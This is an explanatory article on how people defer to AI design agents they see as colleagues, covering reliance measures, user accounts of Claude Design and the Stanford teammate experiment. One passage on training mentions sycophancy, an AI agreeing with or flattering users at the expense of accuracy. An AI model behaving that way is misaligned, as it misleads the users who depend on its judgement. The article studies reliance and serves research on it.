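# Do people defer more to an AI design agent they see as an opinionated colleague?

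## What does it mean to defer to an AI colleague, and how is deference measured?

A design agent is an AI system that produces design work, such as app screens, slides or advertisements, over several steps and explains or defends its choices. Suppose a designer plans six screens for new customers to sign up for a banking app. The agent recommends three, saying that people abandon long forms, and drafts them. The designer puts back one screen for the identity check, and the team ships four. The designer did not defer at all under a common measure that counts only full acceptance of a recommendation, but moved two thirds of the way toward the agent's recommendation under another that measures how far a person shifts from their original plan. Neither measure shows whether four screens were a better choice than six.

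Some people who work with AI design agents have come to regard them as colleagues, and the worry is that people check a colleague's work less closely than a tool's output. Perceived colleagueship is the degree to which a user regards an AI as a fellow worker rather than a tool. This attitude does not have to lead to deference, which is a behavior.

### What a design agent does, and where its opinions come from

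In Claude Design, a product from the AI company Anthropic, the user describes what they need and the model builds a first version. The user then refines it through conversation, comments on particular elements, direct edits or sliders. During set-up, the agent reads a team's code and design files and uses them to create a design system, a shared set of colours, type and components that it applies to later projects. Several people can join the same chat with the agent, and a user can send the finished design to a coding agent with a single instruction.

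Other products offer judgement as a feature. Google's *Introducing “vibe design” with Stitch* describes an agent that critiques a design in real time and interviews the user in order to design a landing page. Opinions can also come from written instructions, such as those the developer Trystan-SA published in *claude-design-system-prompt*, which are meant to turn a general language model into an "opinionated" design collaborator. Training contributes too. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, whether or not they are correct, and that readers take a statement without a "perhaps" as confident. But the same training can amplify sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, so a confident tone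 does not by itself make an agent opinionated. An opinionated agent states its own preferences and gives reasons for them, even when the user disagrees. The agent in the sign-up case fits this definition because it argued for three screens to a user who wanted six.

### Three ingredients of an "opinionated colleague"

The phrase "opinionated colleague" combines a role label, a display of opinions or personality, and shared stakes. Each can vary independently.

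The role label is what people call the agent. Fast Company Middle East's *Figma’s new agentic design tool is like getting an ultra-fast coworker* applies the label "coworker" to the agent in Figma, a widely used design program. Calling it a plug-in instead would not have changed the software. An agent displays opinions or personality through its behaviour, such as by saying which screen it would cut, and perhaps by showing a consistent taste or a sense of humour. The label doesn't determine this behaviour, since a program that everyone calls a tool can offer opinions and an "AI teammate" can follow instructions without comment.

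Shared stakes, or interdependence, exist when a person's reward or evaluation depends on a partner's performance as well as their own. A designer has a stake in an agent's work if, for example, the designer's bonus depends on completed sign-ups and the agent's screens affect that number. With an AI, the dependence is mostly one-way, from the person to the AI. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Putting AI on the Org Chart* that an employer cannot discipline an AI system as it would a person.

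The split matters because an experiment usually changes one ingredient, and its result applies only to that one. Wiles and colleagues gave managers identical documents with built-in errors and varied who had supposedly drafted them: an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex. ALEX-3 voiced no opinions about the documents and had no bonus that depended on them. The comparison can therefore show the effect of a label, but not the effect of an agent that argues back. The label was also not the only difference between the conditions. The text for finance managers placed ALEX-3 on the department's organisational chart and said it had been on the team for six months, while the AI tool was something the manager had "recently started using". A manager might sensibly check a new tool more closely than one that had been in use for six months, regardless of the label.

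A company can quickly drop an agent's job title, but taking away its opinions would also take away the criticism that makes it useful, and shared stakes depend on how the company evaluates its staff. A manager could not tell which of these to change from a finding that "AI colleagues" win more acceptance.

### Deference, good and bad

Deference means adopting another's judgement in place of one's own, or approving it without forming one's own. The term implies no criticism. A designer who has seen the agent's last forty recommendations hold up in user tests, and accepts the next one for that reason, is deferring and is probably right to.

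Deference becomes over-reliance when a user accepts AI output that is wrong, or worse than what they would otherwise have chosen. Under-reliance is rejecting output that was better. Appropriate reliance is accepting good AI advice and rejecting bad advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, traces a stricter definition to *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023). Under that definition, the person must be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and must act on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will get good results without meeting that standard.

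### Measuring how far a person moves

Most experiments borrow a procedure from research on human advice. A person answers a question, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed worked this way, nearly always with crowd workers rather than practitioners. The first answer is needed to distinguish deference from agreement. If a designer had already planned three screens before the AI recommended three, shipping three would show only agreement.

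The simplest measure is the switch fraction, which He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, define as follows:

switch fraction = decisions changed to match the AI / decisions on which the person and the AI first disagreed

A designer who disagrees with the agent 50 times and switches to its view in 20 of those cases has a switch fraction of 0.4. He et al. also use two measures from Schemmer et al. that account for correctness. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched, out of those where the person began wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person held firm, out of those where the person began right and the AI was wrong. High scores on both indicate good judgement about advice, while a high score on only the first indicates a person who tends to follow the AI whether it is right or wrong.

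All of these treat advice as something a person takes or leaves. In the sign-up case the designer ended on four screens, which matches neither the agent's answer nor the designer's own, so the switch fraction records no switch. For answers on a scale, researchers use the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first answer to the advice that the person covers:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

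The designer began at six, the agent advised three, and the team shipped four:

weight of advice = (4 − 6) / (3 − 6) = (−2) / (−3) = 2/3

A weight of 0 means the person did not move, and a weight of 1 means they adopted the advice outright. Had the team shipped seven screens, the weight would have been −1/3, a move away from the advice; had it shipped two, the weight would have been 4/3. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review prints the fraction upside down, which would turn the designer's 2/3 into 3/2.)

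The ratio is unstable when the advice is close to the first answer. If the agent had recommended five screens instead of three, dropping a single screen would have scored 1. One remedy is to fit a single set of weights to all the decisions together, so that rounds where the advice is further from the first answer count for more. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) does this for a forecasting task in which people saw recommendations from two AI systems. The fitted weights were 0.37 on one system, 0.28 on the other and 0.35 on the person's own first forecast.

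### Measuring what a reviewer catches

These measures all require a first answer, so they can't capture the second form of deference, approving work without forming a view of one's own. A manager who skims an agent's slides and approves them, for example, has no initial position to abandon. Researchers measure this form by planting errors in the work and counting how many the reviewer finds. A drop in that count can indicate automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and miss errors that one's own checking would have caught.

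Three numbers summarise the result:

precision = real errors flagged / all items flagged

recall = real errors flagged / all errors present

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a set of slides contains ten errors, and a reviewer flags eight items, six of which are real errors. Precision is 6/8, or 0.75, recall is 6/10, or 0.60, and F1 is about 0.67. F1 is useful because it combines precision and recall, either of which can be misleading alone. Flagging every line on every slide would give perfect recall, and flagging only one obvious typo would give perfect precision. Wiles and colleagues gave the managers in their study 20 minutes to review up to five documents and calculated F1 from the counts pooled across those documents.

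Evidence of deference comes from comparing randomly assigned groups that review the same documents. If the group told that an AI employee wrote the documents catches fewer errors, differences in skill or fatigue are unlikely to explain the gap. A low F1 alone does not show deference, since the reviewer may be tired or new to the subject.

### When a rise in acceptance is an improvement

Imagine that a design agent makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are better than what the designer had in mind and 20 are worse. At first the designer accepts 70 of the 100. After a change, perhaps to the agent's job title, the designer accepts 80. The table gives three ways this could happen. A right call means accepting a good recommendation or rejecting a bad one.

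| | Good accepted (of 80) | Bad accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Right calls (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 60 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Designer chooses better | 74 | 6 | 80 | 88 |
| Designer accepts more of everything | 68 | 12 | 80 | 76 |
| Designer lets more bad ones through | 62 | 18 | 80 | 64 |

Acceptance rises by 10 in each case, but the number of correct decisions rises by 18, rises by 6 or falls by 6. An experiment that reports only acceptance cannot distinguish these cases.

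In the third row, the designer makes more correct decisions overall but also accepts two more bad recommendations. The eight extra good recommendations outweigh the two extra bad ones only if the harm from a bad one is less than four times the benefit of a good one. That may well be true for button colours, but it may not be for a sign-up flow if one of the bad recommendations is to drop the identity check.

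A real experiment had results much like those in this row. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with reasons for each. The second group followed correct advice more often (77.4% of the time against 67.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). It was still more accurate overall (66.9% against 61.8%). The fall in overrides is less certain, because a test across all four groups in the experiment found no detectable difference on the cases where the AI was wrong. Anyone who followed every verdict would have scored 75%, well above the average in either group, because people lost more accuracy by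 overruling correct advice than they gained by overruling wrong advice.

Such results have led to a dispute over what over-reliance is. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that counting accepted errors does not distinguish following the AI too often from following it on the wrong occasions. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own, γ = Pr(final = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ own answer). A person over-relies when that level exceeds that of an ideal decision-maker with the same information.

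Suppose each designer in the table started out disagreeing with all 100 recommendations and had enough information to tell the good from the bad. Under their approach, the ideal designer would accept exactly the 80 good ones. The designer in the last row also accepts 80, and so does not over-rely in this sense. All 36 of that designer's wrong calls come from accepting the wrong recommendations, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss. The designer in the first row under-relies by accepting only 70. An ideal designer limited to 70 acceptances would accept only good recommendations and make 90 right calls. So 10 of the first-row designer's 30 wrong calls come from accepting too few recommendations and 20 from poor selection.

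The two problems need different remedies. Telling people how accurate the agent is may correct how often they follow it, but they also need a way to recognise its bad recommendations. Most of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review count each piece of bad advice accepted as a case of over-reliance, and by that count the designer in the last row over-relied 18 times.

### Trust is not reliance

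*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), like most of the field, distinguishes trust, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, from reliance, which is acting on that party's advice. People often do one without the other. Ibrahim and colleagues list reasons to rely on a system that have little to do with trusting it, such as saving time or reducing workload. A designer on a deadline may ship an agent's draft despite thinking poorly of its taste. People can also express high trust in a system because it agrees with them, which is not deference.

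Wiles and colleagues asked managers whether they wanted someone else to review the documents again, and the answers depended heavily on whether money was at stake. When the request was free, 98% of the managers in the AI-tool group said yes. This fell to 45% in a second version, where a request paid off only if the manager had missed more than half of the errors, and cost money if the manager had caught most of them. A free request is therefore closer to a statement of attitude than to a decision. The same experiment measured felt responsibility separately, by having managers divide 100 points of accountability among themselves, their team, the organisation's leadership and the AI system. Researchers need to measure both responsibility and checking, because a manager can feel less responsible for a document and still check it just as carefully.

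Users' accounts of an agent that came to feel like a colleague are evidence that they saw it as one. These accounts can suggest that users checked the agent's work less, but only a record of what they accepted or missed can show it.

### Scoring reliance when there is no right answer

Design work seldom has a clear right answer, unlike the question of whether a used car is overpriced, which three experts can settle by agreeing on a verdict. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the standard measures fail on this kind of work for several reasons. A user may take the agent's layout and reject its wording, so there is no single piece of advice to accept or refuse. The exchange also runs over many turns, and an early suggestion can shape what the user later thinks of as their own idea. For example, when a designer settles on four screens after planning six, the agent may already have influenced the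 original plan.

One suggested measure of deference is how much of the AI's draft survives into the final version, for instance by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. This works even when there is no right answer, but it can't show whether a draft survived intact because it was excellent or because nobody read it.

They also suggest judging by outcomes, so that over-reliance means relying on the AI and failing to reach the goal. This suits a sign-up flow better than most design work because a team can count completed sign-ups, but the team still has to decide which outcome matters and how long to wait. Four screens might bring in more customers in the first week but also lead to more locked-out customers in the third month. A bad result may also be bad luck, so to learn whether six screens would have done better, the team would have to show six screens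 to some customers and compare the results.

Results from tasks with right answers may not carry over to design. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier research suggesting that people are less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks, so designers may defer less on matters of taste than car buyers do on prices. But a designer who does defer on taste will rarely get a clear signal that it was a mistake.

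A design can contain clear errors, such as text too pale to read, a price that differs between two screens, or a form with no way back. Researchers can plant such errors to score over-reliance in design work, much as Wiles and colleagues did with budgets and job descriptions. When the choice is between a photograph and a drawing on the first screen, researchers can measure how far the designer moved toward the agent's preference, but they usually can't measure whether the designer was right to move.

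## What do users say changed when a design agent began to feel like a colleague?

One of the fullest accounts by a user is a 2026 blog post, *Claude Design fundamentally altered my understanding of AI*, by a long-time programmer who has spent several years on a recipe and shopping app that he and his wife use every day. He had an idea for marketing it to a small group of people but held back because the design embarrassed him. He could see that his screens were bad but didn't know how to improve them, and had been assembling them by formula from ready-made interface components. On other projects he had hired freelancers through the marketplace 99designs, where a job cost thousands of dollars and each revision took at least a day.

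### A "design giant" for $200 a month

He uploads a screenshot to Claude Design and asks for a better-looking screen with the same functions. In under thirty seconds, it returns several mock-ups and explains the aim of each. He asks for the code for only the parts he likes and adds it to the app himself. He thinks several complex screens now look professional. He writes that he has hired a "design giant", a reference to the advertising executive David Ogilvy's advice to hire people bigger than oneself.

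He still rejected some of the agent's suggestions. The mock-ups often didn't quite work as screens, so he adapted them. His app is blue and green, but the agent's code kept making terracotta the main colour, and one snippet labelled a dark blue "terracotta". When the agent asked whether to add terracotta back to the theme, he said no. He concludes that such flaws matter little when the result is so much better than his baseline.

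He has a point if over-reliance means accepting something worse than he would otherwise have chosen, because the alternative was his own clunky screen. But a skilled designer might have picked a better screen from the same mock-ups, and he may not be able to tell. He describes correcting function, the colour scheme and small slips in the generated code, such as a divider aligned to the top instead of the bottom. In each case he already knew what he wanted. He gives no example of arguing with the agent over whether a layout or typeface looked good. He is more guarded about AI-written code, which he can judge, and wonders whether he will be able to understand and maintain the program he ends up with.

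He writes that the work felt like collaboration when a mock-up failed in a useful way. An element that could not work would lead to an idea for one that could, and he and the agent would refine it over several rounds. The agent currently clutters the canvas with outdated designs, and he would prefer to think of it as an "employee" who knows the app's design and remembers it. He does not ask for the agent to have stronger opinions.

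Some of the talk of being colleagues came from the agent itself. When one user told it that working together was "absolutely thrilling", it replied that it was glad "the partnership" was unlocking the part of the work that felt heaviest. He opens his post with that reply and calls it disconcertingly accurate.

### A role and a taste that every user gets

Anthropic appears to have defined a working relationship between Claude Design and its user. In April 2026, Valiukas recorded the traffic between his browser and Claude Design while it built a website (*Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*). The instructions to the model began by calling it "an expert designer working with the user as a manager". But on the product page, *Claude Design*, Anthropic tells users, "You're the designer, start to finish."

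According to Valiukas, the instructions also require the model to ask at least ten questions before it starts, state its choice of fonts and colours before building, offer three or more variations, and check with the user before adding content. He captured only one session, so other users may get different instructions. But users who had never seen these instructions would still meet an agent that interviews them, commits to a direction and presents options, much as a hired designer would. *a brief overview of claude design* notes the many follow-up questions, calls the output "pretty decent" and reports mixed feelings overall.

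The agent's taste is less personal than it may seem to someone working with it alone. Nate Parrott, the Anthropic product designer who built the tool, warns that without direction Claude picks one of its favourite looks, which readers would "probably recognize" (Parrott (2026), in *How the product designer who built Claude Design uses it*). Terracotta, which the recipe-app programmer kept removing, also appears in the palette of the surf-retreat site that Valiukas had Claude Design build. Donska (2026), in *AI Makes Bad Design Look Good Enough*, complains more broadly that AI-driven product design produces screens that are technically correct but interchangeable. A colleague with firm preferences brings something the rest of the team lacks, but an agent that brings the same preferences to thousands of teams may make their products look alike, even if each team thinks it is getting individual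 advice.

Users can also get harsh opinions from Claude by asking for them. *I asked Claude what made its design look generated* (2026) describes a developer who had no designer to consult about a sidebar tool that looked coherent but faintly machine-made. The developer asked Claude only to criticise the design it had produced, and Claude listed glows in the corners, gradient fills, an animation on every page load, rows that lifted under the cursor and the same rounded corners everywhere. The developer removed or cut back everything on the list. Before asking, the developer had felt vaguely uneasy about the design but had no diagnosis to compare with Claude's.

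A day after release, the developer called the new version an acceptable improvement but wasn't fully convinced, and recalled praising the previous look too before growing uneasy with it. The developer's judgement seems to work "on a delay", noticing the signs of a generated design only after a few days of use. Someone like this could look carefully at a poor design on the day it arrived and still approve it, so more checking at that point would not help much.

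### How professional designers describe the work

Parrott has an obvious interest in the product's success, but he defers little to the agent when he works. He does much of his thinking before he writes a prompt, sometimes on a walk. He then asks for ten options, expects one or two to be good, and tells the agent to combine the parts he likes. He makes the final adjustments to size and alignment by hand. He talks about collaborating with Claude, but when he wants an opinion on which version of a design works, he generates 15 versions and takes them to his human colleagues.

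Edwin Morris, a designer at the trading firm Jane Street, described a similar shift in *I design with Claude more than Figma now*, which the firm published in February 2026, before Claude Design existed. At a previous job, he used Google's Gemini to generate wireframes (rough screen layouts) and threw them all away. He was using AI for things he was already good at, and it did them worse than he would have. Now he builds working prototypes with Claude. He values the "free, unlimited iteration" and notes that Claude was unbothered when he changed his mind for the fiftieth time, though a human colleague would probably have minded. Part of the appeal for Morris is that he can reject the agent's work without offending anyone, which ought to make rejection easier.

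Morris worries that the people who review his work may feel that only the code is open to question, because they now get a finished feature instead of a mock-up to discuss. He adds a note to each prototype saying it is still a proposal. If finished-looking work discourages objections, a team may accept an agent's choices without much scrutiny, even if the designer who used the agent questioned every one.

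*Vibe Designing* is by an engineer who, much like the recipe-app programmer, can usually tell when a design is good but doesn't always know how to produce one. But the engineer credits a partnership with human designers for turning a "logical" product into an excellent one.

### Why these accounts are weak evidence

All these writers chose to publish, and people who found the tool passable and moved on have little reason to. The recipe-app programmer had never written a blog post before, and wrote this one in the hope that someone on the Claude Design team would take it as thanks. Critics also choose to publish, and often write early. *Claude Design just dropped* appeared the day after the launch and warned that anyone who leaves the designing to AI will ship "very expensive mediocrity". Walter and Woolery (2026), in *The Roundup*, decided after a few days that the tool was not yet a "Figma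 killer". Both judged the product before any working relationship had time to develop.

The warm accounts also don't show whether affection for an agent makes users accept more of its work. Good drafts lead users to like the agent more and accept more of its work, so the two would rise together even if affection had no influence on acceptance. The programmer's story fits this explanation. He began with his sign-in screen because little depended on it, saw at once that the tool might solve his design problem, and wrote about giants and employees afterwards. To separate the effects of quality and affection, a researcher has to keep the work the same and change only the relationship, as Wiles and colleagues tried to do by giving managers identical documents under different labels.

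None of the writers measured their own checking of the agent's work, either. The programmer reports the terracotta he caught, but he may have missed other flaws without knowing it. When he wrote the post, he hadn't yet shown the redesigned app to customers, who might have found some.

### What designers want from an AI partner

In *Imagining Design Workflows in Agentic AI Futures*, Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and colleagues (2025) asked designers more systematically how AI should take part in their work. They showed ten people 21 illustrated cards about a team designing a hiking app with help from a fictional agent called Idy. Participants said what Idy should do at each point, and on some cards they then criticised a solution the researchers had written. The paper describes the participants as professional designers, though seven of the ten had research jobs and one was a communications project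 manager. The sessions averaged 54 minutes.

Participants gave the agent five roles: coordinating work, looking after files and references, keeping the designer on track, reframing ideas and sparking new ones. Some wanted it to disagree. One suggested that it be more than a neutral tool and offer counterexamples early in a project, when a team needs divergent ideas. Another proposed that it sometimes misfile material on purpose, so that unexpected combinations might inspire the designer. But participants wanted people to keep making the creative decisions. One would welcome the agent's ideas while exploring, but refuse them when under pressure and carrying out a plan. Nobody in the study worked with a real agent, so these are only intentions, and a designer who intends to keep the final say may still approve a draft without reading it.

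In *An Exploratory Study on How AI Awareness Impacts Human-AI Design Collaboration* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), twenty people with at least three years of design experience developed concepts for an e-scooter and for headphones while talking to an AI built on GPT-4 Turbo. They designed one product under each of two conditions. The study used the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which hidden human operators perform functions that participants attribute to the machine. In the "aware" condition, an operator noted what the designer was doing every 60 to 90 seconds and passed this to the model with an image of the canvas. In the other condition, the model received only a general prompt about the current step.

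The team analysed the conversations of 14 participants, after excluding three who ignored the set steps and three who typed too much instead of speaking. Designers started more exchanges with the aware AI (26.9 on average, against 21.0), and those exchanges were shorter (10.1 seconds, against 13.9). In interviews, some said that the aware AI behaved more like a collaborator, and three were glad to feel noticed when it mentioned what they were doing. The experimenters had pointed out the features of each condition beforehand, which may have encouraged such comments. The aware AI also had better information, so people may have liked it simply because its suggestions were more relevant.

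In the same study, participants described a design AI disagreeing with them. One complained that the unaware AI, which did not know what the designer was working on, "kept disagreeing with me", and spent many exchanges arguing, for instance over whether the product was for students or office workers. This participant found the aware AI more intelligent and its suggestions more reliable. Another didn't know whether to insist on their own design or accept the AI's, found it too slow to debate each point, and went with their own ideas. A third enjoyed the unaware AI's tangents and said it was "like a friend". The disagreement came mostly from the unaware AI, and it reduced the AI's influence on at least one participant. One designer said the AI that felt more cooperative followed their thoughts first and then added its own suggestions, which makes it a pleasant colleague but not an especially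 opinionated one.

Cheng and colleagues did not measure deference, but they noticed a possible sign of it. A folding mechanism appeared nine times in the e-scooter concepts, across both conditions and regardless of the type of customer the designer had chosen, and the AI had proposed it every time. But folding is an obvious idea for a scooter, and nobody recorded the designers' ideas before the AI made suggestions, so there is no way to tell how many would have thought of it anyway.

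### What 1,534 employees want from human and AI co-workers

The largest of these studies covers knowledge workers in general. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 Microsoft employees, listed 75 co-worker qualities, and surveyed 1,534 more employees in July and August 2026. In the survey, 732 people rated how important the qualities were in a human co-worker, and 802 rated them for an AI. Each person saw about half the list. The AI group also rated how far working with AI had felt like working with a co-worker rather than using a tool. Their average was 3.6 out of 5, between "somewhat" and "quite a bit". About one in ten of the 20,000 people invited replied, and people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply.

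Respondents wanted candour from AI even more than from people. They rated the importance of a group of qualities, including expertise and not just telling people what they want to hear, at an average of 4.35 out of 5 for AI and 3.98 for humans. "I don't need a lap dog or yes man!" one wrote. They cared less about warmth in AI, rating qualities such as empathy and encouragement at an average of 3.58. For most of these warmer qualities, a sizeable minority said they were unimportant or even harmful in an AI. Many respondents also wanted people to keep ownership of results. One interviewee welcomed AI's knowledge but said it had no taste, which they believed comes from experience.

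Respondents who saw AI more as a co-worker had somewhat different priorities. For each extra point on the co-worker question, they rated warm, supportive qualities 0.13 points higher on the five-point importance scale, and a group of qualities that included showing sources, uncertainty and limits 0.04 points higher. Their demand for candour did not detectably change. If seeing AI as a colleague made people less interested in inspecting its work, the rating for the group that included showing sources should have fallen. But its rise was tiny, and people who feel close to AI may simply rate most qualities higher. Choudhuri and colleagues also relied on what people said they valued and did not record what they checked.

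One interviewee explained that people stop checking a colleague's work after working with them, realising that they are extremely good, and coming to trust them. The same person did not trust AI "blindly" and held it to a much higher standard of accuracy. Sharing a role with AI had not been enough for this worker to check it as little as a trusted human colleague.

Respondents' complaints about other people were less reassuring. They gave 991 usable answers about what counts as good or bad practice when a co-worker uses AI. Nearly two thirds said that co-workers should read and verify the work before passing it on. About one in six objected to co-workers who treat the AI's answer as settling the matter, including one respondent whose colleague had used an AI's legal analysis to argue with them in their own field. People may notice uncritical deference more readily in a colleague than in themselves.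 But respondents were often guessing how much their co-workers had checked, and they were not asked whether these co-workers saw AI as a colleague or as a tool.

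## What did the original experiments on social responses to computers find, and what do they predict?

In the 1990s, communication researchers at Stanford University ran experiments on how people treat computers. Most of the computers displayed plain text and followed fixed scripts. According to the researchers' theory, known as Computers Are Social Actors (CASA), people respond socially to computers without thinking about it, meaning that they follow rules they normally apply to other people, such as politeness or team loyalty. If CASA is right, a designer could defer to an agent as they would to a teammate while sincerely describing it as software. Users' own accounts of the relationship would then be a poor guide to its effects.

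### Replacing a person with a computer

Reeves and Nass, in *The Media Equation* (1996), describe the method in seven steps. A researcher picks a published finding about how people treat one another, for example that people like those who praise them, even when the praise is undeserved. The researcher finds the sentence that states the rule and replaces the second person mentioned with "computer", which gives the prediction that people will like computers that praise them. The researcher then makes the same change to the description of the original experiment, so that a computer tutor, for example, replaces a human one. Finally, the researcher runs the new experiment, analyses the data by the original standards, and works out what the result means for people who design and use the technology.

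Reeves and Nass counted 35 such studies of computers, television and other media. In one, people rated a computer more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different computer did.

The method produces definite predictions, but the new experiment usually has no human partner. Researchers compare groups of people who all worked with computers, then check whether the pattern matches the older findings about people. A match reveals little about whether people respond as strongly to a computer as to a person. Johnson and Gardner (2007), in *The Media Equation and team formation*, point out that measuring the difference requires an identical set-up in which some participants believe their partner is a person and others believe it is a program. Shechtman and Horowitz (2003), in *Media inequality in conversation*, ran such an experiment with scripted text replies. Participants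 who thought they were talking to a person showed many more of the behaviours that establish a relationship. CASA findings are therefore better evidence of the direction of a social cue's effect than of its size.

### Social rules without belief in a machine mind

In *Machines and mindlessness* (2000), Nass and Moon explain social responses to computers as mindlessness, an idea they take from the psychologist Ellen Langer. A person in a mindless state attends to a few cues, follows the script they bring to mind, and overlooks other cues that would show the script doesn't fit. Computers supply several cues that people otherwise get only from other people. They produce words, their replies depend on what the user did earlier, and they do jobs that people used to do. According to CASA, these cues are enough to trigger rules the user has practised since childhood, even while the user knows that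 the machine is not a person.

Reeves and Nass add an evolutionary explanation. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so treating it as one was a safe default. But their experiments don't test this explanation, and a habit learned in childhood would produce the same results.

Responding mindlessly to a computer as if it were a person differs from sincerely believing that it has feelings. Someone who mistakenly believes this has a reason to be polite to it. The participants in the Stanford politeness experiments were unlikely to believe it, since they used computers every day and many wrote their own programs. When the researchers explained the prediction afterwards, all of them said they would never change an evaluation to be polite to a computer. Reeves and Nass take these denials as evidence that the response was unconscious. Some participants may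 have been embarrassed to admit it, although that would not explain why their ratings changed.

People may instead be responding to the programmer, who does have feelings. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested this by giving everyone the same interaction but telling some participants they were dealing with computers and others that they were dealing with the programmers. Griffin's textbook chapter *The Media Equation of Byron Reeves & Clifford Nass* describes a test of this kind in which people who had the programmer in mind rated the machine as less competent and less friendly. If computer users were already thinking about a programmer, mentioning one should have made no difference. The comparison was imperfect because the machine called itself "I" in the programmer version and "this computer" in the other.

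Under CASA, designers already know that the agent is software, so reminding them should do little to reduce deference unless it changes what they attend to while making a decision. If deference came from a false belief about the agent instead, correcting that belief should reduce it. Reeves and Nass accept that people can override a social response by thinking, as a frightened viewer can repeat that a horror film is only a film. But this takes effort, is hard to sustain, and tends not to happen when people are tired or distracted.

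### The teammate experiment

The Stanford experiment most relevant to AI colleagues separated two features of an "opinionated colleague", the label and the shared stakes. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) began with two things that make people feel part of a human team. The first is identity, or being called a member. In a 1990 experiment by Wilder, people wore badges with a team's name and sat in a room with the same name. They were more influenced by messages they thought came from teammates, although the messages were the same in every condition. The second is interdependence. In a 1986 experiment by Mackie, people whose cash prize depended on the group's performance conformed more to the group's opinions than people who could win on their own.

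Nass and colleagues recruited 56 undergraduates and varied both factors in a 2×2 design. They told half the students that they belonged to the "blue team" and would work with a teammate called the "blue computer". They told the other half that each was a "blue individual" working with a "green computer". Separately, they told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that they would be evaluated only on their own work.

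The task was the Desert Survival Problem, in which a person ranks 12 items by how useful they would be for surviving in a desert. The items included a flashlight, a map, a pistol and two quarts of vodka. Each student first ranked the items alone. The experimenter then took the student to a second room, where the student wrote down the computer's ranking and exchanged comments with it about each item. The student typed their thoughts, and the computer displayed a prepared text, for instance that the flashlight was the only reliable way to signal after dark. Every student saw the same texts. Afterwards the student made a final ranking and filled in questionnaires. The session took about 50 minutes.

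A program generated the computer's ranking from the student's own ranking by a fixed rule, without using any knowledge of deserts. If a student put an item second, for example, the computer put it fifth. Every student therefore faced the same amount of disagreement, so the researchers could compare how close the final rankings came to the computer's. A student who moved that item from second place to fourth would have covered two of the three places, a weight of advice of 2/3 for that item. Nass and colleagues instead measured the distance that remained, so a smaller distance meant more conformity. They also told all the students that the computer might lack some of the information the task required, so that they would feel free to rely on it as much or as little as they liked.

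Each F value in the results table compares the difference between groups with the variation within them. Chance alone produces values around 1 on average, and with this many students a value above about 4 is statistically significant. The *d* columns convert each F value into the difference between the two halves of the sample in standard deviations, assuming the halves are equal in size.

| Measure | Same evaluation: F | Same evaluation: *d* | Team name: F | Team name: *d* |
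|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt like a team | 12.46 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Felt similar to the computer | 10.64 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Felt cooperative | 27.90 | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Felt open to influence | 14.34 | 1.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Rated the information as high in quality | 8.62 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| Rated the information as friendly | 4.92 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Moved toward the computer's ranking | 10.80 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

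Students who expected to share the computer's evaluation scored higher on every measure, including the last, which recorded what they did rather than what they said. The team name had no detectable effect on any of them. (The published F values do not show which way the small differences for the team name ran.)

### How much weight the result can bear

For conformity, the conversion from F to an effect size is:

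*d* = 2 × √(F / N) = 2 × √(10.80 / 56) ≈ 0.88

If the scores followed a bell curve, about 81% of the students who shared an evaluation with the computer ended up closer to its ranking than the average student who did not. That is a large effect for such a brief instruction. Nass and colleagues didn't publish the average distances between the students' rankings and the computer's, so we can't tell how many places the students moved.

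With only 56 students, the experiment was likely to produce an exaggerated estimate. A difference had to reach about 0.54 standard deviations to count as significant, so the experiment could have detected a true effect of 0.3 only if chance had inflated the measured difference. The margin of error around the estimate of 0.88 runs from roughly 0.3 to 1.4. The result is therefore good evidence that shared evaluation raised conformity in this setting, but weak evidence of how much.

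The same problem affects the finding on the team name. Nass and colleagues argue that sample size does not explain the null result, because every F value for the name was below 1. But an experiment of this size would miss a true effect of half a standard deviation more than half the time. The name may still have a moderate effect, since the conformity data are compatible with one as large as about 0.65.

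Although the team name failed here, it might work elsewhere. Nass and colleagues suggest that a team name influences people only when it leads them to feel they depend on each other. Their students already knew exactly how they would be evaluated, so they learned nothing more from the name. This fits the finding that the name made no more difference among students who shared an evaluation than among those who did not (F = 0.01 for the interaction). At work, people often don't know how their employer will divide credit and blame, so a designer who hears that the company has hired an "AI teammate" might infer that the two of them will succeed or fail together. The label would then have an effect.

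The other explanation, from Johnson and Gardner, is that the blue team had no opponents, so its members had little reason to think of themselves as a side. In the classic human experiments on arbitrary groups, participants know that there are at least two groups.

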